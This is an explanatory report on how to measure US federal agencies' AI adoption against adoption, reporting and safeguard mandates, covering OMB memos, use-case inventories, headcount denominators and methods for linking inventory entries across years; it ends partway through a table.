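# Measuring How Much AI Government Agencies Use, Compared with What Policy Requires

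## What agencies are told to do with AI and what they must report

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting email, modelling the weather, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and assessing visa applicants. Since 2020, US presidents, Congress and the White House budget office have given federal agencies a growing set of instructions about their use of AI. It is hard to tell whether agencies follow these instructions, because most of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves. Finding out requires comparing official lists with audits, contracts, staff surveys, software logs and published documents, and working out what each source misses.

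The US lists count AI by use case, meaning one specific purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses it. Each year most agencies must compile and publish a use-case inventory, with exceptions. Other countries keep similar public lists, usually called AI registers. In remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an analyst of the US law welcomed the choice of "use cases" over "projects" because it gives government more flexibility. But that flexibility also lets each agency decide where one purpose ends and the next begins, so two agencies with identical software can report different totals.

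### Three kinds of mandate, three gaps

An adoption mandate requires agencies to use more AI. A reporting mandate requires them to disclose the AI they use. A safeguard mandate requires them to test, monitor or otherwise control risky uses, or to stop them. These are separate requirements, though people often combine them when they ask whether an agency "complies with AI policy". An agency can use AI heavily but report it poorly, or report every use but test none of them.

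In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies had "experienced a widening gap in adopting AI" and blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. Measuring that gap requires counting active users, meaning people who used a tool within a stated period, as well as software licences. It also requires estimating unsanctioned use, which is staff use of AI tools that their agency has not approved or does not know about.

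Reporting can be measured by its coverage, the share of actual AI uses that a source records. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* shows that coverage can be low. It listed 241 entries in 2024, up 1,507% from the year before, which implies 15 entries in 2023. The department's use of AI is unlikely to have grown sixteenfold in a year, so much of the rise is probably older uses that had not been listed.

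The Small Business Administration is one example of an agency with a gap in its safeguards. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general (its independent auditor and investigator) found that it needed an AI governance board and better classification of its risky AI uses. The deadline for such boards had passed almost fifteen months earlier.

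### How the US rules developed

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term. The order contains early forms of all three kinds of mandate (Federal Register, 2020). Trump encouraged agencies to keep using AI and set nine principles for it, including accuracy, traceability and regular monitoring. A council of chief information officers had 60 days to design an inventory format. Agencies then had 180 days to produce their first inventories of current and planned uses that were non-classified and non-sensitive, and had to repeat the exercise every year. Within 120 days of finishing an inventory, an agency had to publish it and adopt a plan to fix or retire any AI that broke the principles. Agencies only had to "strive" to carry out that plan within another 180 days, subject to existing resources.

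Officials at first wanted the inventory to help agencies find others doing similar work and reuse their methods, according to MeriTalk's *Preventing Suicide Fighting Climate Change Agencies Detail AI Use Cases*. A list for that purpose needs only the examples worth copying, but oversight requires a list that includes uses an agency might prefer not to advertise. Much of the later trouble with inventories comes from using one list for both purposes.

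Congress then wrote the system into law. Under the AI in Government Act of December 2020, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for federal agencies and collects their inventories, must issue guidance on agency AI and update it every two years for a decade. Each agency must respond within 180 days with a public plan for following the guidance or a written statement that it neither uses nor expects to use AI. The Advancing American AI Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, made the inventory a legal requirement. As codified in the U.S. Code, it gave OMB 60 days to start requiring inventories and obliges it to keep requiring them for five years, a period that ends by February 2028. Unless Congress renews the requirement, the inventory will then depend on executive orders and memos, which a president can withdraw.

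President Biden added heavier safeguards through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and the OMB memo that followed from it, M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024. Agencies had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, the official responsible for an agency's AI use, including risk decisions. They had until 1 December 2024 to apply required practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI or stop using it. Roughly 16% of the 2,133 use cases that 41 agencies made public for 2024, or about 340, fell into those categories, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

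Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. OMB kept the chief AI officers, their interagency council, the governance boards, the inventories and most of the safeguards. It merged the two Biden-era risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes as a simplification that also narrows the focus. FedScoop noticed that the new list of examples omits election integrity and the imitation of a person's voice or likeness without consent.

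The larger change was in emphasis, with OMB now telling agencies to "lean forward" on adoption and remove bureaucratic obstacles. In January 2025, Trump had ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days (Executive Order 14179). The plan, published that July, recommended that agencies give every employee whose work could benefit access to advanced language models, with training, as far as practicable. A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, again lists faster adoption across government as an aim.

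Neither M-25-21 nor the Action Plan sets a target for how many staff should use AI, how often, or for how many tasks. Auditors can check compliance with the reporting and safeguard mandates against dates and required fields, but anyone who claims that an agency has adopted "too little" AI must choose their own standard.

### Deadlines under the current rules

The dates below come from M-25-21 and OMB's separate instructions for the 2025 inventory, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). "Large agencies" are the 24 covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a financial management law.

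| Due | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Every agency | Name a chief AI officer |
| 2 July 2025 | Large agencies | Convene an AI governance board |
| 30 September 2025 | Large agencies | Publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use |
| 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that it uses no AI |
| 22 December 2025 | Every agency except Defense and the intelligence agencies | Send the inventory to OMB |
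| 29 December 2025 | Every agency | Update internal policies and adopt one on generative AI |
| 28 January 2026 | Every agency except Defense and the intelligence agencies | Publish the inventory |
| 3 April 2026 | Every agency except the intelligence agencies | Document safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it; publish any waivers |

The inventory dates had already slipped once. In June 2025, OMB set 4 November for submission and 2 December for publication, and the submission date fell during a government shutdown. OMB had published its instructions in earlier years but did not do so this time, so FedScoop learned of the original dates from a leaked copy.

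Agencies must still compile an inventory in 2026, because OMB requires one "at least annually". The 2025 instructions set no dates for the next round, but they require agencies to list once more any use case they reported for 2025 and have since dropped, marked as retired.

### From the agency to the public

Offices that use AI report to their agency's chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory and sends it to OMB. The agency also posts a public version on its website, and OMB then combines the public versions into one file. No outsider checks the entries during this process. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, are responsible for checking them and decide when to do so.

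Each entry gives the stage of development (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired) and states whether the use is high-impact. OMB applies that label to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or access to jobs, credit and government services. The label applies even if there is a human in the loop. OMB presumes that a long list of purposes qualifies, including patient diagnosis, facial recognition in police work, immigration risk assessments and decisions on benefits. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

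Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Pre-employment screening and hiring are on OMB's list. But according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), the government's personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person actually makes the decision and the software only assists, but an inventory entry cannot show whether that is the case.

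Agencies must apply the minimum risk management practices to high-impact AI. They must test each system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review. They must also monitor the system in use, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision must be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal, and users and the public must have a way to give feedback. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The inventory form has nine questions on these practices, most of them multiple choice, and agencies answer them only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

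A chief AI officer can also grant a written waiver that excuses a use of AI from one or more of the practices. The officer must find that following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year, but does not need OMB's approval. OMB also expects the same officer to promote AI across the agency and speed up its use.

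### What the rules leave out

The exemptions differ by mandate, most importantly for the Department of Defense. Defense does not have to list its individual use cases, but it must apply OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI and publish any waivers from them. On paper, then, a published waiver could be the only way the public learns about a Defense use. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the safeguards. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, meaning computer systems for military, intelligence and similar work, whichever agency runs them.

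Basic and applied research is mostly exempt too. Agencies must still include it in the inventory when the aim is to build an application for the agency, when the AI already influences decisions about individuals, or when the agency has agreed to move it into operations. Some bodies fall outside the legal definition of an agency, including the Federal Election Commission, GAO itself and government-owned laboratories run by contractors. Independent regulators, which Trump's 2020 order left out, are now included.

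Reporting rules are lighter for commercial off-the-shelf AI, meaning ready-made products such as office chatbots. OMB lists 20 common uses that agencies may report in aggregate, including drafting documents, summarising reports, generating code, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone by face. An agency confirms that the use exists and reports it once, however many offices share it. A tool used throughout a department can therefore be reported the same way as one that a single team tried. The purchasing rules in the companion memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), probably cover a word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI, but not an ordinary one that happens to suggest text.

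Agencies may also leave entries out of the public version where disclosure law allows it, for instance to protect police methods. OMB does not accept embarrassment as a reason, and it tells agencies to remove only the sensitive details when the rest can be released.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses an existing statutory definition of AI, does not change any statute and does not require agencies to rewrite old documents. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a change in the law. The order takes its definition from title 15 of the U.S. Code, while the inventory rules use a different one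 from a 2019 defence act, though the two overlap heavily.

The new name mainly makes government documents harder to search. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use in December, sometimes on the same page. The State Department, for example, introduced a supply-chain programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times later on the page. Searching for either term alone will now undercount, and a fall in mentions of "AI" after September 2026 is not evidence that agencies use less of it. This report still uses "AI".

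### Comparable duties elsewhere

Other governments have different reporting rules. The United Kingdom requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to score a system's likely impact before launching it and to publish the result. Systems with higher scores need stricter safeguards. Australia began in 2024 by having each agency name an accountable official and publish a statement about its AI use as a whole. The Netherlands has run a national algorithm register since 2022, but there is no general legal duty to fill it in. Under the European Union's AI Act, public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database once the Act's high-risk rules take effect, with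 entries on policing and migration kept in a non-public section.

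## Deciding what counts as adoption

OMB does not define "adoption" in M-25-21, and officials use the word for different things. The General Services Administration (GSA) gives every employee access to a chatbot and calls this "enterprise access and cultural adoption". Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting head, instead counted daily users, who he said made up half the staff on average, at a conference covered by FedScoop. Anyone who wants to measure adoption has to decide what counts as adoption before collecting any numbers.

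### The steps from an order to a decision

A tool typically goes through seven steps between a White House order and a decision about a member of the public, and each step leaves evidence in a different place.

| Step | What has happened | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Leaders have told staff to adopt AI | Executive orders, OMB memos, agency strategies |
| Purchase | The agency has signed a contract or holds licences | Contract, spending and licence records |
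| Security authorisation | An official has accepted the security risk of running the tool | Authorisation files; a field in the inventory |
| Pilot | A limited group is trying the tool | Inventory |
| Deployment | Staff may use the tool for ordinary work | Inventory; audits |
| Regular use | Staff use it week after week | Usage logs; staff surveys; bills, if the price depends on use |
| Reliance | Its output shapes decisions | Case files; audits; interviews; traces in published documents |

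The State Department's chatbot illustrates the middle steps. According to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, the department started with 300 users, expanded the pilot to about 3,000 and then rolled the tool out across a workforce of roughly 100,000. The first two figures are for people trying the chatbot, while the last includes everyone who could use it.

Tools can also skip steps towards adoption. An agency that builds its own software has no licence to buy. GAO found that vendors sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for any, so an agency can acquire AI without ordering it. An employee who pastes work into a personal chatbot account goes straight to regular use without a purchase, authorisation or inventory entry to record it.

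The inventory does not clearly separate deployment from use. OMB treats a use case as operational if it is "being actively authorized or utilized", so an authorized system can count as deployed even if nobody uses it.

Bills have also been a poor guide to how much AI an agency uses. Until the end of September 2026, an agency could get ChatGPT for $1, however many people used it. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that the deal replacing that offer charges by consumption, with no access fee or minimum spend. Under the new deal, a rising bill at a constant price means more use, but that use could come from a thousand occasional users or from one office running a large batch of documents.

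Reliance matters most to the public and has the weakest evidence. OMB accepts that the people making a decision may not know how much AI influenced it, so even an honest survey answer can be wrong. Some use may leave no record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance under which staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow recordkeeping rules.

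Reliance can also grow without any change in the software. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who said in October 2026 that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. If an agency loses the people who check a tool's output, it relies on the tool more, but its licence count and inventory entry stay the same.

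### Five measures, applied to an invented agency

A hypothetical agency has 20,000 staff, and its head orders all of them to use AI. The agency buys 12,000 chatbot licences, its security office authorises the product, and after a short pilot it offers an account to each licence holder. Of these, 9,000 activate their accounts and 4,000 use the chatbot in a typical week. The agency's inventory lists 30 AI use cases, 12 of them deployed and none retired. The agency also decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and AI sorts, summarises or scores 25,000 of them.

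| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases per agency | Listed use cases ÷ reporting agencies | 30 ÷ 1 = 30 | How many purposes has the agency listed? |
| Share of use cases deployed | Deployed use cases ÷ listed use cases that are not retired | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% | How much of the list is past the trial stage? |
| Licences per employee | Licences ÷ staff | 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 60% | How many staff could use the tool? |
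| Active users per employee | People who used the tool in the period ÷ staff | 4,000 ÷ 20,000 = 20% a week | How many staff do use it? |
| Share of decisions touched by AI | Decisions that involved AI output ÷ all decisions of that kind | 25,000 ÷ 100,000 = 25% | How often does AI play a part in the outcome? |

The agency can truthfully report that 60% of its staff have adopted AI if it counts licences, 45% (9,000 of 20,000) if it counts activated accounts, or 20% if it counts weekly users. It could also divide weekly users by licences and report that a third of licence holders use the tool every week. That ratio is useful for deciding whether to renew the contract, but it leaves out the 8,000 staff who have no licence.

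Reports often treat these steps as the same. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* described about 29,000 paid Copilot licences in the Australian government as "30,000-plus users". GovExec's May 2026 headline, *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*, was based on an official's remark that orders had provided "availability" to about 3.4 million people.

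Each of the five measures can rise while the other four stay flat:

- **Use cases per agency** rises when an agency splits entries or lists things it used to leave out. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425 in a year and put the increase down to reporting changes, mainly the inclusion of research projects.
- **Share of use cases deployed** rises when an agency abandons projects. If the invented agency drops ten unfinished ones and marks them as retired, its share goes from 12 ÷ 30 to 12 ÷ 20, or from 40% to 60%, and not one more tool is in operation.
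- **Licences per employee** rises to 100% if the agency buys another 8,000 licences, even if they all sit unused.
- **Active users per employee** rises when more licence holders start to use the chatbot, or when the agency switches from counting weekly users to counting monthly ones. A figure without a stated period is close to meaningless.
- **Share of decisions touched by AI** could jump from 25% to 100% if the agency applied its existing scoring software to every claim. The same few specialists could run it, with no new licence and no new inventory entry.

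The last case is the most worrying for safety oversight. A scoring model with five operators can affect every claimant, while a chatbot that thousands of people use to polish emails has little effect on anyone's benefits. Licence and user counts are therefore poor measures of how much AI affects the public, though they are reasonable measures of whether an agency is obeying an adoption mandate.

The share of employees who use a tool depends on the number of staff as well as the number of users. The federal civilian workforce shrank by 10.3% in 2025 (DeSilver, 2026, *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office*), so a tool that kept the same number of users through the year would show a rise of about 11% in users per employee. At the Education Department, which lost 42.6% of its staff, the rise would be 74%.

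Published headcounts for the same agency also differ. PYMNTS reports that the State Department has roughly 100,000 employees, which presumably includes people hired locally at embassies. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) lists 27,403 civilian employees in January 2026, while the personnel data that DeSilver used show 11,713 a month earlier. If 20,000 people used the department's chatbot, the adoption rate would be 20%, 73% or an impossible 171%, depending on the headcount.

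The Pentagon raises the same difficulty. Its technology chief said in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools, which Fortune (2026) calculated as 43% of about 3.5 million. Dividing the same number of users by the department's civilian workforce alone would give an impossible adoption rate of more than 200%.

### What counts as one AI use

Measures based on use cases also depend on what each agency treats as AI and as a single use. The definition in M-25-21 covers all kinds of machine learning, and OMB adds that no system is too simple to qualify. The definition excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office routines) and anything else that follows only rules written by people. An AI inventory can therefore include a small statistical model that learns from past cases to predict which applications will arrive late, but omit a benefits calculator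 with thousands of hand-written rules that automates far more decisions.

Some systems combine fixed routines with AI. GSA lists a project to connect its process-automation software to an AI service that extracts data from invoices, forms and emails. The extraction qualifies, though the fixed routines alone would not.

Statistical languages, such as R and SAS, pose a similar problem when an agency lists them as AI uses. An analyst can use R to train a predictive model or to calculate an average. Only the model could meet OMB's definition, and the use case would be whatever the agency uses the model for. An entry that names only the language is closer to a record of a licence than of a use, because it shows that staff have a tool capable of AI but not what they do with it.

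AI inside ordinary software is harder to count consistently. M-25-21 uses a legal definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. Yet OMB's inventory instructions require agencies to include embedded AI, and the list of common uses that agencies report in aggregate includes AI-assisted word processing and AI-driven map applications.

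The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears disputes over workplace safety, answered "yes" to five of the 20 common uses in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). For three of them, including editing images and improving written work, it named the product only as "Microsoft 365 apps". It answered "no" to drafting documents and summarising reports, the tasks most people would use a chatbot for. An analyst who counts any "yes" as adoption would put this commission in the same group as an agency that has built its own models.

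One product can also fill many rows of an inventory. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only commercial AI products. It names Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in nine rows, each with an estimate of 1–100 licences or users. Adding up those rows could give a total as high as 900, when the commission may have had 100 licences or fewer.

The Justice Department took the opposite approach in its 2024 inventory, which is also defensible. When several of its components used the same commercial tool for the same single purpose, the department could combine those uses into one entry.

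Even within its own list, GSA counts use cases inconsistently. It counts "Phase 1" and "Phase 2" of a system that looks for threats in computer logs as two use cases. It counts Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, as one, though that entry combines document checks, face matching, detection of fake faces and fraud analytics. GSA also has separate entries for its own staff chatbot, the chatbot service it offers other agencies, and Google's Gemini.

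The practical answer is to count products, purposes and people separately. The Trade Commission's nine rows then become one product with nine purposes and perhaps 100 users, which fairly describes what it has. An analyst can group entries by product name where the agency supplies one, but has to read the entries for custom systems one at a time.

### Testing an official claim

Government-wide figures for chatbot adoption are rare. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, gave one in April 2026, when he said that in 2025 "more than three quarters" of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* includes the remark but doesn't list the agencies.

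Ueland's claim cannot be right as worded if "employees" means civilian employees. The act covers 24 agencies, so "more than three quarters" means at least 19. GAO's staffing figures show only 16 with 10,000 or more civilian employees in January 2026, down from 17 in June 2025, when GSA was still large enough. DeSilver's figures for December 2025, when inventories were due at OMB, also give 17, including GSA with 10,346 employees. Even if all 17 had given every employee a chatbot, the share would be 71%.

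He may have included contractors, many of whom have agency accounts but whom GAO's figures leave out. Even so, a count of 19 would require at least two more agencies to pass 10,000. The next largest were Housing and Urban Development, with 6,299 employees in December, and the Small Business Administration, with 5,779. They would have needed about 3,700 and 4,200 contractors with access, respectively.

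A smaller denominator does not support the claim either. Leaving out Defense, which does not file an inventory, gives 16 of 23 agencies, or 70%. Also leaving out the US Agency for International Development, which had shrunk to 370 people, gives 16 of 22, or 73%. The claim may instead come from adding up overlapping rows like the Trade Commission's.

Even a corrected figure would describe deployment, not use. A figure from the forms on commercial AI may not show how many people had opened an account, because those forms combine licenses and users in a single column, "Estimated # of Licenses/Users". The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* describes the numbers in its version as "estimated license counts".

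The threshold of 10,000 also doesn't account for agency size. It equals 90% of the Labor Department's 11,155 civilian employees in January 2026, but only 2% of the 445,256 at Veterans Affairs. If both departments reached it, they would count equally towards Ueland's three quarters.

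## Counting AI uses from an agency inventory

In April 2026 two trade publications used the same OMB file to report how much federal AI use had grown in a year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase at 105%, and FedScoop put it at nearly 70%. The figures differ because they start from different versions of the 2024 total. Both measure growth in reported uses, which can reflect fuller reporting as well as more AI. To get a more useful number, an analyst has to collect the right files, read each year's instructions, separate entries by stage of development, remove duplicates and link entries across years before comparing totals.

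### Collecting the files

OMB publishes its combined spreadsheets on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The page for OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) holds the data for 2023 and 2024, and OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* has its own page. OMB combines only the lists that agencies have posted, so any use that an agency withholds completely is missing from the file. In 24 rows, 15 of them NASA's, the agency lists a use but withholds details, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of OMB's file from August 2026.

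Agencies keep editing their own lists after OMB has copied them. OMB last updated the 2025 file on 14 April 2026, but the spreadsheet on the Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page dates from 4 May. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, mention that Homeland Security retired four uses in a July update. OMB's file is better for comparing agencies because it captures them all at about the same time. For a single agency, its own latest version is better. A dated copy is worth saving in either case, because the agency may overwrite the original.

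The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has one file for 2024, which lists individual uses. For 2025 there are two files to collect, a list of individual uses and a "consolidated" list of common commercial uses.

This split probably explains why published counts of reporting agencies disagree. Government Executive reported 56 submitting agencies, while Valerie Wirtschafter counted 41 in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Das and colleagues found 45 in the commercial file. An agency can submit an inventory and still be missing from the 41 if it lists only commercial products, as the US International Trade Commission did.

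If the 56 agencies are those that appear in at least one file, then 30 appear in both (41 + 45 − 56), 11 only in the list of individual uses and 15 only in the commercial one. The overlap is larger if the 56 also include agencies that told OMB they use no AI. Either way, the average should be taken over the 41 agencies that list individual uses, which gives 88 uses per agency. Dividing by 56 gives 64.

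### Reading that year's instructions

OMB changes its rules on what belongs in the inventory. The table compares OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) with the instructions for 2025.

| | 2024 rule | 2025 rule | Likely effect on the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Leave it out, unless the AI influences decisions about individuals or has an agreement to move into operations | Leave out only basic and applied research, and include even that if it aims to build an application for the agency | Higher |
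| Retired uses | Keep them on the list, marked as no longer in use | List them once more as retired, after which they can go | Lower |
| Common commercial tasks | Give each use its own entry, with a question identifying it as commercial | Answer yes or no once for the whole agency, in a separate file | Lower |

The 2024 rule let agencies exclude research, which it defined using the government's budget instructions. That definition covers work to "devise new applications using available knowledge", so an agency could leave out almost any tool it was still developing in a laboratory. The 2025 wording brought many of those tools into the inventory. The other two changes lower the total, so comparing the 2024 and 2025 totals cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

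The instructions also determine which questions agencies must answer for each entry. Brookings found that a majority of 2025 entries gave no details about who had developed the AI, while Das and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of answers to the same question were blank. Both can be right because OMB required an answer only for pilots and deployed uses, and Das and colleagues excluded all other entries. Counting every blank cell as missing information would therefore overstate how often agencies failed to answer required questions.

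Das and colleagues labelled every question for every entry as required, not required, optional or unspecified. They then sorted the answers into six groups: a substantive answer, an explicit "no", "not applicable", blank, unknown and withheld. The most important distinction is between "no" and blank, because an agency that leaves the question about appeals blank has not said that people cannot appeal.

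### Separating the stages

The total of 3,611 includes plans, trials and abandoned tools. AI Analytics counted the entries at each stage, and subtracting those counts from the total leaves 338 entries with no recognised stage.

| Stage in the 2025 file | Entries | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
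| No recognised stage | 338 | 9% |

Brookings reported that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. This matches the table, where 1,919 of 3,273 uses (59%) were in those stages. The total includes retired uses. Without them, 65% were in pilot or pre-deployment and 35% were deployed.

Agencies have deployed between 32% and 42% of the AI uses they have not retired, depending on how many of the 338 entries missing a stage are in operation. At most 1,378 of the 3,611 entries describe deployed AI, so it is wrong to say that federal agencies "use AI in 3,611 ways."

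Stage labels have to be matched before they can be compared across years. In 2024 OMB offered five options, including "Initiated" and "Acquisition and/or Development". Das and colleagues combined those two as pre-deployment, and counted "Implementation and Assessment" as a pilot and "Operation and Maintenance" as deployed. Some agencies didn't use the options. NASA, for example, described navigation software for its Mars rover as "In production", which could fit more than one stage. The 2023 form had no fixed options, so anyone including that year has to interpret each agency's own words.

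### Removing duplicates

Inventory entries with the same title do not always describe the same use. The Justice Department has two entries called "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", one from the bureau that handles firearms and explosives and one from the office that deals with Interpol. The two offices may well use the product for different purposes. The department also listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice in 2025, once under the Bureau of Prisons and once under the Office of Justice Programs. Both entries listed risk scores as the output.

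Whether to merge such pairs depends on what is being counted. Someone counting systems should count PATTERN once, while someone counting uses should read the two descriptions and keep both entries only if the offices do different things with the scores. A sensible way to find these pairs is to sort each agency's entries by title, then by vendor and product, and read every group that shares one of these. Recording the merging rule also helps, because another analyst could reasonably choose a different rule and reach a different total.

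### Linking entries across years

Between 2024 and 2025 the inventory grew by 1,478 entries. Agencies could have kept every old use and added 1,478 new ones, or dropped hundreds and added more than 1,478. To find out which, an analyst has to match the uses in the 2024 file to those in the 2025 file.

Outsiders have to link entries from different years by name and description because the public inventories lack consistent identification numbers. Agencies give OMB an ID for each use, but OMB's instructions for both years let them delete that column from the public version. The combined 2024 file has no ID column. The 2023 numbers end in the year, most of the 2025 numbers follow another format, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no number. OMB could probably link many entries quickly using the numbers it receives, although FedScoop reported that not every agency maintains them as required.

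Das and colleagues did this for all three inventories. For 2024 and 2025 their procedure worked as follows:

1. They compared entries only within the same agency, after removing capital letters, punctuation and the term "AI" from the titles.
2. They accepted pairs with identical titles, provided that the title appeared only once in each year. This produced 1,126 links.
3. They used the name of the bureau to separate repeated titles, which added 18 links. Another 18 came from long titles where one began with the whole of the other.
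4. They scored the remaining pairs for similarity and used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best set of one-to-one matches.
5. One of the researchers read the 186 pairs that scored high enough, accepted 170 and rejected 16.

The total came to 1,332 linked pairs. The similarity score in step 4 was:

*Score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity*

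Each part runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity combines three measures: how closely the two titles' character sequences match (45%), the share of all their distinct words that appear in both (35%), and the share of words in the title with fewer words that also appear in the other (20%). A pair went to the reviewer if it scored at least 0.48 overall and at least 0.50 on the title. A title score of 0.35 was enough if the descriptions scored at least 0.45.

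Two pairs close to the threshold show why a person had to check the matches. Homeland Security listed a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" in 2024 and a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" in 2025. The titles share two of their six distinct words and scored 0.51, which added 0.37 to the total. The descriptions added 0.04 and the bureau names added almost all of the possible 0.08, for a total of 0.48. The reviewer rejected this match. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" had a total only slightly higher, at 0.51, and their descriptions had no similarity, but the reviewer accepted the match, presumably because a prototype had become a product.

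The links that Das and colleagues made appear reliable. They followed 150 uses from 2023 through 2024 to 2025, then compared the results with links made directly between 2023 and 2025. Of the 144 uses that had a direct link, 143 had the same result both ways. This test cannot detect links the method missed, and no list of correct matches exists to check against. Brookings, which matched entries by agency and name, found only a little over 1,000 pairs.

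The linked pairs account for 62% of the 2024 entries and 37% of the 2025 entries, leaving 801 entries from 2024 and 2,279 from 2025 unlinked. A use can lose its link when an agency renames it, splits it or moves it to another bureau, so a missing link doesn't show that a 2024 use was abandoned or that a 2025 use is new.

OMB requires agencies to list a dropped use once more as retired. The 2025 file has 314 retired entries, and Das and colleagues linked 258 of them to 2024, so the rest can account for at most 56 of the 801 unmatched entries. At least 745 remain unexplained. Agencies may have renamed or merged them beyond recognition, moved them to the commercial file or decided that they no longer met the criteria. Some may belong to agencies that filed no inventory for 2025, and agencies may have dropped others without listing them as retired.

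Linked pairs also show what happened to earlier plans. Of the 543 linked uses in pre-deployment in 2024, 75 were deployed a year later, 128 had been dropped and 269 were still in pre-deployment. Pilots did better, with 51 of 171 deployed and 29 retired. These results are less encouraging than the Brookings interpretation, which took the large share of pilots and undeployed projects as a sign of rapid growth. Among all linked uses, the number marked as deployed fell from 584 to 579, because the 129 new deployments were fewer than the 101 retirements and reversals plus the 33 previously deployed uses that had no recognised stage in 2025. Any increase in the number of entries marked as deployed must therefore come from entries without a link to 2024, which are the hardest to interpret.

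### Working out the growth in 2025

The 105% figure compares the 2025 total with the 1,757 uses on OMB's page on 17 December 2024, one day after the submission deadline, when only 37 agencies were listed. By 23 January 2025 OMB had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The four added agencies were Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16), which account for the entire difference of 376. The 105% figure therefore compares a list that includes the Justice Department with one that does not, and there is no good reason to use it.

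Measured from the final 2024 count, the increase is 69%. But much of it comes from NASA's jump from 18 uses to 425, which the agency attributed to reporting research it had previously left out. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA was following new rules and feedback on its 2024 submission, and that its strategy and actual use had not changed in any major way. NASA's additions made science the most common subject in the whole inventory.

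The next agency to check is the Energy Department, which also does a great deal of research. Its list grew from 79 uses to 340 in 2025, an increase of 330%. In 2023 the department attributed an earlier jump to clearer rules on what counted as research and development, and its total fell the following year. FedScoop reports no explanation from the department for the 2025 rise.

| Agencies included | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
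|---|---|---|---|
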